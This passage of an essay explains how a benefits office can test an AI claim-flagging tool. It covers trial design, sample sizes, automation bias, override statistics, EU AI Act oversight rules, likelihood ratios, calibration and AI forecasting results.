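3. Staff draw random samples of flagged and unflagged claims, and experienced caseworkers recheck them without knowing which are which.
4. The office compares the flags and the caseworkers' choices with the results of the rechecks.

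The office should also agree beforehand to correct any mistake found in a recheck. Otherwise it could knowingly leave someone underpaid for the sake of the experiment.

Shadow running can reveal the tool's error rates on current claims and faults in how it receives data. It also shows how much work the flags would create. If the tool flags 8% of 50,000 claims a year, caseworkers will get nearly 80 flags a week. If they have time to check only 50, managers know before the launch that they will need more staff or fewer flags.

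But it can't show what caseworkers do once they see the flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a compromise used in another breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result. Cases with a high enough score then went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked them out. The office could likewise let caseworkers choose claims first and add the flagged ones afterwards. This keeps their judgement independent, but it takes more of their time, and the flags now affect claimants.

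### Minutes saved, by the users' own account

In the last three months of 2024, the UK government tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, with 20,000 of its employees (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, and the government found that 82% of them wouldn't want to go back to working without it. A ministerial statement, the UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025), described the experiment's methodology as "robust".

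However, the 26 minutes came from users' own reports, and the experiment had no formal comparison group. Another part of the same government, the Department for Work and Pensions, made this criticism in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The department, which runs the country's benefits system, surveyed 1,716 of its Copilot users and 2,535 employees without Copilot. After adjusting for differences such as their jobs and attitudes to AI, it estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

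A comparison group is an improvement, but the department acknowledges that the trial had limits. Licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, who may have been more comfortable with technology in ways the adjustment didn't capture. Nobody had measured how long tasks took before the trial, and the 19 minutes is still based on what staff reported. The two trials covered different people, so the lower figure doesn't show that the first trial exaggerated by seven minutes. The benefits office also can't learn much about caseworkers from either figure, since the department left frontline staff, such as those in Jobcentres, out of its trial.

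The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) shows how estimates of time saved are made. Users kept a diary for a week, though only 32% of participants returned one. For each task, they recorded how long it took with Copilot and estimated how long it would have taken without it. Analysts used the difference to calculate the time saved. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the analysts sensibly counted the time as lost.

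To check the diaries, analysts then watched six Copilot users and five other employees do assigned tasks. Eleven people are too few to establish an average. Overall, the Department for Business and Trade found small time savings on most tasks, especially writing, while scheduling and making images took longer with Copilot. It found no evidence that the savings had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed an improvement either.

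The two large figures are both self-reported, and there is no measured figure of similar quality to compare them with. People may well have saved time, but they had to guess how long a task would have taken without the tool, and such guesses can shift with expectations. Over the weeks of the laboratory trial, people who used the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. Yet Hong and colleagues found little difference in what the two groups completed.

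The benefits office could avoid guesswork by using its case system to time caseworkers with and without flags, and counting the correct decisions each group makes in a week. It should still ask caseworkers what they think of the tool, because they will find ways around one they dislike.

### Randomising claims, caseworkers or branches

If the office lets caseworkers volunteer for the tool, the keenest or most able will probably sign up, and the office won't know whether the tool or the volunteers produced the result. Random assignment solves this because the groups then differ only by chance, though the office still has to decide what to assign.

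The office could randomise claims, so that every caseworker sees flags on some claims and works without the tool on others. This cancels out differences in skill between caseworkers. But the managers in the example think flags will make caseworkers more attentive, while the caseworkers think the opposite, and either effect would carry over to the claims handled without the tool. Someone who has learned to skim unflagged claims may skim those too. To find out who is right, the office has to randomise caseworkers, so that one group always works with the tool and the other always works without it.

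That takes far more data. A rough rule gives the number of claims needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two error rates and d is the difference between them. Suppose caseworkers now decide 4% of claims wrongly and the office hopes the flags will bring this down to 3%. Then p is 0.035, d is 0.01, and the office needs about 5,400 claims in each group, all of them rechecked. If it hopes to halve the errors to 2%, about 1,200 will do. (By the same rule, the laboratory trial would have needed about 330 people in each group to detect a doubling of the 6.6% success rate.)

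These numbers apply when the office randomises claims. If it randomises caseworkers instead, it has to multiply the numbers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of claims per caseworker and ρ measures how similar the results of one caseworker's claims are. With 100 claims per caseworker and a ρ of only 0.02, the multiplier is about 3. The office would need about 16,000 claims and 160 caseworkers in each group, which is more than most offices have. A smaller office could run the trial with other offices or accept detecting only large effects.

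A randomised trial of a few months will also miss rare disasters and slow changes, such as caseworkers losing the skill to spot mistakes unaided or fraudsters learning how to avoid being flagged.

A stepped introduction is often easier to arrange. Suppose the benefits office has eight branches. All of them start without the tool, and managers draw lots to decide the order in which they get it:

| Branches | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
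|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Without | With | With | With | With |
| C and D | Without | Without | With | With | With |
| E and F | Without | Without | Without | With | With |
| G and H | Without | Without | Without | Without | With |

Analysts compare branches with and without the tool in the same month, and each branch with its own past. Because whole branches switch, analysts can detect effects that they would miss in a trial on individual caseworkers, such as a backlog of appeals.

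The months with the tool are mostly the later months, though. If winter brings more complicated claims, the tool will look worse than it is unless the analysts allow for the season. If the tool is updated in month 3, branches G and H will never use the version that A and B started with. With only eight branches, one badly run branch can also distort the result.

### Fixing the outcome in advance

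Some convenient outcomes would make almost any flagging tool look good. The number of mistakes found will rise if caseworkers simply check more claims. The share of flags that caseworkers agree with will be highest where they accept every flag without reading the claim.

MASAI offers a better pattern, because it paired a saving in work with a limit on harm. The benefits office could aim to catch more mistakes per hour of checking, provided the share of honest claimants paid late doesn't rise by more than a set margin. It should take both figures from random samples of claims, and the staff who recheck those claims shouldn't know which group each came from. Late payments also show up within weeks, while appeals can take months.

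As with its own test, the office should write down the outcomes, the margin, the number of claims and the end date before the trial starts. Bean and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both registered their plans in advance. The finance department and the tenants' group will probably want different margins, and they should argue about them before either side knows which margin the tool would meet.

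### When the tested model is already out of date

A supplier could dismiss most of this evidence as out of date and ask why an office should care how people did with a product that nobody sells any more. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models had replaced all three models tested by the time the results appeared in print. MASAI took nearly five years from enrolling its first woman to its final report.

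I think the supplier is right about the tool's accuracy. But the same reasoning applies to good results, so a supplier can't cite a favourable trial of an old version as proof that the new one works.

How people question a tool and misread its answers may last longer. The models in the medical study already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when they worked alone, so a more knowledgeable model could have gained at most five percentage points there. Some 60 points went missing in the conversations. A newer model would close that gap only if it drew more information out of people or made the right answer easier to recognise. It might do both. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether better models will help real users or just widen the gap. (Choosing the course of action is different, because the models alone were right only 56% of the time and had plenty to learn.)

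Limited evidence suggests that these problems last. The same losses appeared with three models, though all three were of roughly the same generation. Bean and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which radiologists and other doctors with AI assistance did worse than the AI alone. Hong and colleagues studied trained users in a different field, with models about a year newer, and found that people still had trouble getting accurate answers from the models.

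*MentalHospital* (2026) compared 12 language models with clinicians at interviewing simulated psychiatric patients, which gives some evidence on whether models have learned to ask better questions. The clinicians scored 4.25 for the professionalism of their interviews and the best model scored 3.72, although the best models matched or beat the clinicians on empathy, diagnosis and treatment. But simulations predicted real people's behaviour badly in the medical study. Repeating that study with current models and new participants would test the question directly, but none of these researchers has done so.

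Such a repeat needn't take long. Bean and colleagues collected all their data in under eight weeks, and most of the delay came afterwards, in analysis, review and publication. The benefits office can use its results without waiting for a journal to accept them.

After each update, the office can measure the new version's accuracy by rerunning its own test and shadow running the tool for a few weeks. It should repeat the trial with caseworkers when an update changes what they see, such as the number of flags or the reasons given for them, or when the tool starts to make different kinds of mistakes. For example, caseworkers who have learned that the old version was usually wrong about self-employed claimants may keep ignoring those flags after the supplier has fixed the fault.

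## When to follow an output and when to override it

Reliance is the extent to which a person's final decision follows the AI output. A caseworker relies on the tool too little if they still ignore its flags about self-employed claimants after the supplier has fixed the fault, and too much if they stop every flagged payment without opening the file. The office wants caseworkers to follow the tool when it is right and override it when it is wrong, but they have to decide without knowing whether it is right.

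### Too much reliance and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgment or other evidence is right. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes two forms of it. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when a caseworker delays a claim because the tool flagged it, even though the payslips are in order. They make errors of omission when they do nothing because the system raised no alarm, as when a caseworker skims an unflagged claim and misses an obvious mistake. Both errors predate today's AI, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence of them from aviation and other work with simpler automated systems.

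The opposite error is to reject a correct output. Some people do this because they distrust algorithms. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) links the error to self-anchoring, an attachment to one's own first judgment.

If the question has a yes-or-no answer and the caseworker and the tool disagree, one of them must be right. That leaves four possible results:

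| | The caseworker was right and the tool wrong | The tool was right and the caseworker wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker keeps their own judgment | Correct override | Wrong override |
| The caseworker follows the tool | Wrong deferral (automation bias) | Correct deferral |

The office can fill in this table only if caseworkers record a judgment before they see the flag and someone later establishes the truth. Final decisions alone aren't enough, because a caseworker who agrees with a wrong flag might have made the same mistake without it.

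### What people and AI achieve together

Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy is harder to achieve because the person with AI must also do better than the AI alone. An office that wants to improve on its current method needs augmentation. If it claims that caseworkers who see the tool's flags decide more accurately than the tool would by itself, it is claiming synergy.

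Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read 420 papers on people working with generative AI, and pooled 1,955 effect sizes from them. An effect size measures the difference between two conditions in an experiment. They used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average results by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual results vary. This lets researchers combine results measured in different units, such as exam scores and task completion times.

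People with AI did better on average than people alone, with a g of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If results follow a bell curve, the average person with AI beat about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 comparisons that also included AI alone, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with a g of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

Two years earlier, the same team had found the same pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), where humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). Most of the AI in those experiments wasn't generative, and the two sets of studies barely overlap, so the shortfall probably isn't specific to one generation of software.

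How well people and the AI each perform alone seems to matter a great deal. In the 2026 analysis, AI helped people much more when it was stronger than they were, presumably because it had more to offer. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were stronger, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. Both findings can hold because people can improve by listening to a better adviser and still do worse than the adviser if they overrule it at the wrong times. Experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task also showed more augmentation and more synergy.

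The synergy figure is less certain than it may seem from the number of papers. It comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrank to −0.20 when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight with unusual results. Comparing the team with whichever of the human or the AI did better alone is also slightly unfair to the team, because that one may have done better by luck. Small experiments reported larger benefits from augmentation, which can happen when those with disappointing results go unpublished.

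The experiments also differed greatly. About 93% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between them rather than chance, so the averages can't predict what will happen in a particular benefits office. Vaccaro and colleagues call their findings on ability and division of labour exploratory because features of the experiments overlap. For instance, the experiments that divided the work may also have used better tools or easier tasks.

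### The condition for synergy

An office can count overrides and deferrals to find out whether its own caseworkers achieve synergy with the AI, meaning that the two together are more accurate than either alone. Campagner and colleagues proved that this happens exactly when correct overrides outnumber wrong ones and correct deferrals outnumber wrong ones. The proof assumes that when the caseworker and the AI agree, the final decision is the one they agreed on.

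The proof is short. When the person and the AI agree, the final decision is the same as theirs, so the team can't gain or lose anything. When they disagree, the team does better than the AI on every correct override and worse on every wrong one. It does better than the person on every correct deferral and worse on every wrong one. Therefore:

team's correct decisions − AI's correct decisions = correct overrides − wrong overrides

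team's correct decisions − person's correct decisions = correct deferrals − wrong deferrals

Synergy means that both differences are positive.

Campagner and colleagues applied this to seven medical studies. In each, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's and then made a final decision. Here are two of the seven, one on knee injuries in MRI scans and the other on growths in the bowel in endoscopy videos:

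| | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overrides | 202 | 954 |
| Wrong overrides | 238 | 251 |
| Correct deferrals | 46 | 827 |
| Wrong deferrals | 21 | 540 |
| Accuracy of clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy of clinicians with AI | 77% | 80% |

The AI helped the radiologists reading knee scans, who were right more often when they deferred to it than they would have been otherwise. But they made 36 more wrong overrides than correct ones, and the team did worse than the AI alone. The endoscopists also benefited from deferring, and they made more correct overrides than wrong ones. Their team did better than either the AI or the clinicians alone.

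Neither study fully meets the assumption about agreement, because both groups sometimes abandoned an answer they shared with the AI. The radiologists did so 12 times, 11 of them wrongly. Their team made 46 fewer correct decisions than the AI, with a net 10 due to abandoning shared answers and 36 due to overrides. The endoscopists abandoned a shared answer 418 times, 245 of them correctly. Campagner and colleagues give a more general result that covers such data. It requires the surplus of correct overrides and the surplus of correct deferrals each to exceed the net loss from abandoning shared answers.

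The knee result is also fairly weak statistically. If overrides were equally likely to be right or wrong and all the decisions were independent, a split at least as uneven as 202 to 238 would happen about one time in ten. Decisions by the same radiologist aren't independent, so chance could produce such a split more often than that. Chance can't plausibly explain the 954 to 251 split.

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies, the three in which clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, clinicians lost accuracy mostly by keeping their own wrong answers. In each of those studies, they wrongly overrode the AI at least five times as often as they wrongly deferred to it. The radiologists, for example, kept their own answer in 440 of 507 disagreements, and when the AI was right and they were wrong, they followed it only 46 times out of 284. These counts suggest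 a different explanation from the "dominance trap" Campagner and colleagues describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. However, people who have just committed to a diagnosis may be unusually reluctant to drop it, so clinicians who see the AI's answer first could instead defer to it too often.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports another study of knee scans, a randomised experiment in which 40 clinicians had to diagnose a torn ligament. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help, whereas wrong deferrals make up only about 6% of the final errors in Campagner and colleagues' knee data. The studies may have counted differently, but an office can't assume that its staff will err in one particular direction.

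If every error counts the same, a caseworker's decision to override a flag helps only when the tool is more likely to be wrong than right about that claim. General doubts about the tool are rarely enough to justify an override when its flags are usually right. A better reason is a fact that wasn't available to the tool. The psychologist Paul Meehl called these "broken leg" cases, after the example of a formula that predicts someone will go to the cinema when an observer knows they have just broken a leg. In the benefits office, the tool might flag a sudden drop in earnings when the caseworker knows that a local factory has closed. Caseworkers can also override a flag when they find that the tool misread a document.

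The benefits office should count correct and wrong overrides separately before it tells caseworkers to trust the tool more, because some errors are worse than others. Suppose caseworkers correctly override 30 flags, which saves 30 honest people from a late payment, and wrongly override 40, which lets 40 overpayments through. These overrides make the results less accurate, but they still do more good than harm if the office considers one late payment to an honest person as bad as two overpayments.

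### Giving people the claims they judge better

An office could have people review only the cases where they are likely to do better than the tool. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. A fact-checking AI judged each sentence 50 times, and the researchers measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed.

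The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of several people was right 71.3% of the time. Using the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone. This slightly overstates the gain, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences.

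People were more accurate on the difficult sentences when they saw search results and quotations from web pages. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they did better where the verdict was right but worse where it was wrong, with no clear benefit overall. Splitting the work and showing people only the evidence raised total accuracy to 91.3%.

This suggests that the benefits office should show caseworkers the evidence, such as the two documents that don't match, but not the tool's risk score. It could also give them more time for claims where the tool reports low confidence, if that confidence proves reliable on the office's own claims. But what works may change as people learn. After participants had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone.

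Studies seem to conflict on whether explanations help people use AI outputs. Vaccaro and colleagues found more augmentation in experiments where the AI explained its answers, while Green cites several studies in which explanations didn't help people use predictions or made them trust wrong ones. The difference may depend partly on whether people learn the correct answers. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had given any participants the correct answers as they went along. Explanations without this feedback were associated with negative synergy (g = −0.31). With feedback, the estimate was positive (g = 0.30), but its uncertainty range (−0.18 to 0.48) included zero.

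None of those studies compared people who got feedback with people who didn't in the same experiment, so feedback may not be the cause. The benefits office could still try it with little extra effort, since it already plans to recheck random samples of claims. It could send each caseworker the results for their own claims every week, including those where they wrongly overruled the tool.

### Whether human review makes an uncertain tool safe

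A caseworker at the benefits office looks at every flag before anything happens. This review can keep the tool's mistakes from reaching claimants only if caseworkers can see the errors, have time to look for them, have the authority to override the tool, and use that authority. Many people would say the review protects claimants well enough that the office doesn't need to settle the questions above. One speaker in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" in this way.

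The EU's AI Act adopts a version of this idea for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

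These duties don't apply yet. An amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It moved the deadline for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). *AI Act update*, from Luxembourg's industry federation FEDIL, gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. Annex III includes systems for deciding who is entitled to essential public benefits, but a supplier might argue that a tool that only picks claims for checking doesn't decide entitlement.

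Article 14 is right to address automation bias, but being aware of the bias doesn't prevent it. Green cites research in which it persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output. In their legal analysis of the Act's mention of the bias, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that providers of AI systems have the duty to enable this awareness. But providers don't control working conditions, such as how many claims a caseworker must close each day.

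#### Seeing the errors

Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, and several studies found that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green also points to an old irony of automation, in which an office buys a tool because it finds mistakes better than caseworkers do, then asks the same caseworkers to find the tool's mistakes.

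Most of Green's evidence predates language models, and his conclusion seems too strong. He mentions a child welfare service in Pennsylvania whose staff caught many of an algorithm's errors. The endoscopists' overrides were right nearly four times in five, and the participants in Jain and colleagues' experiment did better than the AI where it was unsure. People can catch some errors, and how many depends on the task and the tool.

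The number of late payments also depends heavily on whether caseworkers judge independently, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the tool wrongly flags 5% of honest claims, and caseworkers without the tool would wrongly suspect 10% of them. If the office delays a payment only when the tool and the caseworker both object, and their mistakes are unrelated, it delays 0.5% of honest claims. With about 48,000 honest claims a year, that is 240 late payments, compared with 2,400 if the tool decided alone. But if caseworkers accept half of the wrong flags because they trust the tool, 1,200 payments will be late.

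Even biased review would halve the number of late payments in this example, so it is worth having, but 1,200 people would still be paid late. Requiring both the tool and a caseworker to object also lets more mistakes through. If the tool catches 80% of real mistakes and caseworkers independently catch 70%, both will object to only 56%. Their errors may well be related, though, for example if the supplier trained the tool on claims that caseworkers used to find suspicious.

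However good the reviewers of flags are, the office still needs its random checks of unflagged claims.

#### Having the time

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time and the system seems authoritative, though it offers no experiment to support this. The benefits office in the earlier example could run out of time simply because the tool produced nearly 80 flags a week and caseworkers could check only 50. The other 30 or so would go unreviewed, whether the flags lapse or the payments stop automatically. If the payments stop, the tool's output alone determines those claims, whatever the office's policy says about human review.

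#### Having the authority

A busy caseworker who is allowed to override a flag will still tend to accept it if overriding takes a written explanation and a supervisor's approval, while accepting takes one click. Some agencies require this paperwork for overrides, and Green wants researchers to test whether it improves decisions. The benefits office could ask for a short reason whether the caseworker accepts or overrides the flag, or only when the caseworker stops a payment, since that decision can hurt an honest claimant.

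*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions an organisation can ask about its own procedures. These include whether overseers can correct outputs in ordinary cases or only in exceptional ones listed in advance, and whether their disagreements ever change the system. If caseworkers report the same wrong flag every week and nothing changes, they may well stop reporting it.

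#### Using it

Managers can't tell from the number of overrides whether review is working. Green describes official guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if the person agrees with the algorithm too often. That test would catch an office where everyone clicks "accept", but the radiologists overrode the AI in 87% of the cases where they disagreed with it, and did worse than the AI would have done alone. A quota of overrides would encourage caseworkers to override flags that were right.

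The office has to know whether the overrides were correct. As well as rechecking a sample, it could add some old claims to the queue, including a few with flags it knows to be wrong, and see how often caseworkers notice the errors. This also gives them practice in spotting the tool's errors, which Campagner and colleagues recommend. The office should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not which claims are tests, and no real payment should depend on one.

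#### When review becomes an excuse

Green's second criticism is that rules on human oversight can make things worse by giving everyone a false sense of security. He cites *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if it does, it must be good enough to justify that influence. Likewise, the benefits office shouldn't show caseworkers the flags if it doesn't trust the flags enough to let them influence decisions.

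Reviewers can also get blamed for other people's decisions. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a clearly incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work and said facial recognition hadn't failed, though by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives made a serious mistake, but Green argues that the people who chose to use such a system bear more of the responsibility.

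Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works. They would then submit this evidence for public review and approval. The benefits office's trial with caseworkers would supply much of the evidence. Public approval would be harder to apply to a tool that changes every few months, since each update could outdate the evidence. The office might have to seek approval for a range of acceptable results and a schedule of tests, rather than for one version of the tool.

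### Responsibility and appeal

So far, the measure of human review has been how many decisions come out right. Defenders of review can fairly reply that it has other purposes, which accuracy figures don't capture. Someone whose payment stops needs a person who can explain why, listen to facts that don't fit the form and correct any mistake. If the claimant appeals, someone has to answer for the decision.

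*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two requirements that make this idea more precise. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons. "Tracing" requires that its behaviour can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it. A caseworker who approves 80 flags a week without reading them satisfies neither requirement, even if every flag happens to be right, because they didn't understand or affect the decisions they approved.

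So review can be worthwhile even where it adds no accuracy, but token review is still not enough. The reviewer needs time, authority and some understanding of the tool. Suppose the caseworkers reviewing flags are like the radiologists, slightly less accurate with the tool than the tool is alone. The office could still decide to accept a few more errors in order to have someone who can explain each stopped payment and reverse it. The tenants' group might agree if most of the extra errors were missed overpayments, but would probably object if they were late payments to honest people.

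The office can also divide responsibility between caseworkers and managers. A caseworker can answer for whether they read the claim and had a good reason for stopping the payment. A named manager, not the caseworker, should answer for a cut-off that sends caseworkers too many flags, or for buying a tool that is wrong about people with irregular earnings. That manager should have the power to change the cut-off or switch the tool off.

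## How much weight an AI output deserves beside other evidence

A caseworker who opens a flagged claim has to weigh the flag alongside payslips, bank statements and perhaps a note of a phone call. An output is strong evidence for a conclusion if the tool would produce it much more often when the conclusion is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of the output if the conclusion is true by its probability if the conclusion is false.

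Suppose 1% of the office's claims are fraudulent. The tool flags 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90/5, or 18. That sounds impressive, and many people would guess that a flagged claim is probably fraudulent. But out of 10,000 claims, the office would see:

| | Fraudulent | Not fraudulent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
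| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged claims are fraudulent, or about 15%. Honest claims are so much more common that 5% of them far outnumber 90% of the fraudulent ones. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any starting point:

odds after the output = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of fraud start at 1 to 99, and the flag raises them to 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%. That is a good reason to read the claim, but not to stop the payment.

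A flag is stronger evidence of fraud when more of the claims being checked are fraudulent. If caseworkers ran the tool only on claims they already suspected, and 20% of those were fraudulent, a flag would raise the odds of fraud from 1:4 to 18:4, or about an 82% chance. This assumes that the tool's error rates stay the same, but they might well get worse because suspicious but honest claims look more like fraud. In the ordinary pile, reducing wrong flags would make a flag stronger evidence than catching more fraud would. If the tool caught every fraudulent claim instead of 90%, a flagged claim would still have only a 17% chance of being fraudulent. Halving the wrong flags instead would raise that chance to 27%.

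Other evidence can be weighed in the same way. Suppose 40% of fraudulent claims and 4% of honest ones contain a payslip that doesn't match tax records. A mismatch then has a likelihood ratio of 10, and a flag and a mismatch together raise the chance of fraud to about 65%. But multiplying the ratios works only if the two are separate pieces of evidence. If the tool flagged the claim because of the mismatch, a caseworker who multiplies both ratios counts the mismatch twice, and the chance of fraud is still about 15%.

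A paragraph of text also has a likelihood ratio, though it is harder to measure. A language model asked to explain why a claim looks suspicious can probably write something convincing about any claim. If so, its explanation is hardly evidence, except for any facts the caseworker can look up. The office can test this by asking the model to explain why claims the office knows to be honest look suspicious.

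### Whether a stated confidence means anything

Many AI tools attach a probability to their outputs. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which people often confuse. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy, so if a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Sensitivity is how well the confidence ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. A model that put 100% on all its right answers and 99% on all its wrong ones would have perfect sensitivity and terrible calibration.

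In the benefits office, where 1% of claims are fraudulent, a tool that gave every claim a 1% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which claims to check. Poor calibration is easier to fix than this failure to separate fraudulent claims from honest ones. If claims that a tool scores at 90% turn out to be fraudulent 60% of the time, staff can read 90% as 60%, but relabelling doesn't help when fraudulent and honest claims get the same scores.

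Overconfidence can make a forecaster who is usually right score worse than someone who says 50% every time. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't) over many questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who always puts 95% on their favoured answer and is right 70% of the time scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, and putting 70% on the same answers would score 0.21.

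*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel that gave the leading models of the time 300 questions from Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. The models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than a forecaster who used only the base rate.

Servajean and Servajean measured sensitivity in three models from 2025: GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. Each made at least 10,000 yes-or-no judgments on each of three tasks and rated its confidence in every one. One task was to decide whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence. A model that is better at a task also has better information for rating its own answers. To adjust for this, the researchers calculated how good at the task an ideal self-assessor would need to be to produce the same ratings, and divided that by how good the model actually was. A ratio of 1 means that the model's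 confidence ratings reflected all the information available to it.

All three models scored above 0.5 on every task, and none reached 1. Their confidence was therefore informative, though less so than it could have been. The ratios varied between tasks, so a result for missing words may not hold for benefit claims. The study didn't measure calibration, so an office can't use it to decide whether to take "80%" at face value from any of these models, let alone from newer ones.

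In a second experiment, the prompt warned that one of the two possible answers was risky to get wrong, and the models became more reluctant to give it. That is sensible, but if someone edits the tool's instructions to stress the cost of missed fraud, the tool may flag more claims of every kind, and the office's old likelihood ratio no longer applies.

The office can check calibration with the rechecked claims it already has. Staff group the claims into bands by the tool's score, such as 0–20% and 20–40%, and compare the scores in each band with the share of those claims that turned out to be fraudulent.

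### AI forecasters against skilled people

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Metaculus is a platform where people forecast public events. The cup's hundreds of entrants gave probabilities on questions such as the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. Finishing first among hundreds probably took some luck, but Liang's bot was also leading a separate contest for AIs.

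The people in the cup weren't necessarily the best forecasters available. Metaculus also runs a series in which bots face ten professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals, as a team, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The gap had been 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

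A third comparison, ForecastBench, uses questions from prediction markets and questions generated automatically from databases, as Epoch AI explains. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AIs are compared with a single set of human forecasts made two years ago, in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus series, where the bots face live opponents and the result is also close to a draw.

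Dominus (2026) makes a different criticism. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions. By August, 442 forecasters had scored worse than that price, and no forecaster, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. This is the same problem as the payslip, because a forecast that starts from the market price isn't separate evidence from the price. On these questions, an office could do about as well by looking up the price.

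Even if AI forecasters are as good as the best people, these contests test them only on questions that have a clear answer within a few months. The cup has a four-month horizon, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* pointed out this spring that the ForecastBench questions with known answers leaned towards the shortest horizons. Institutions often need forecasts that look years ahead. A forecaster at an AI firm told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge on those, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously.

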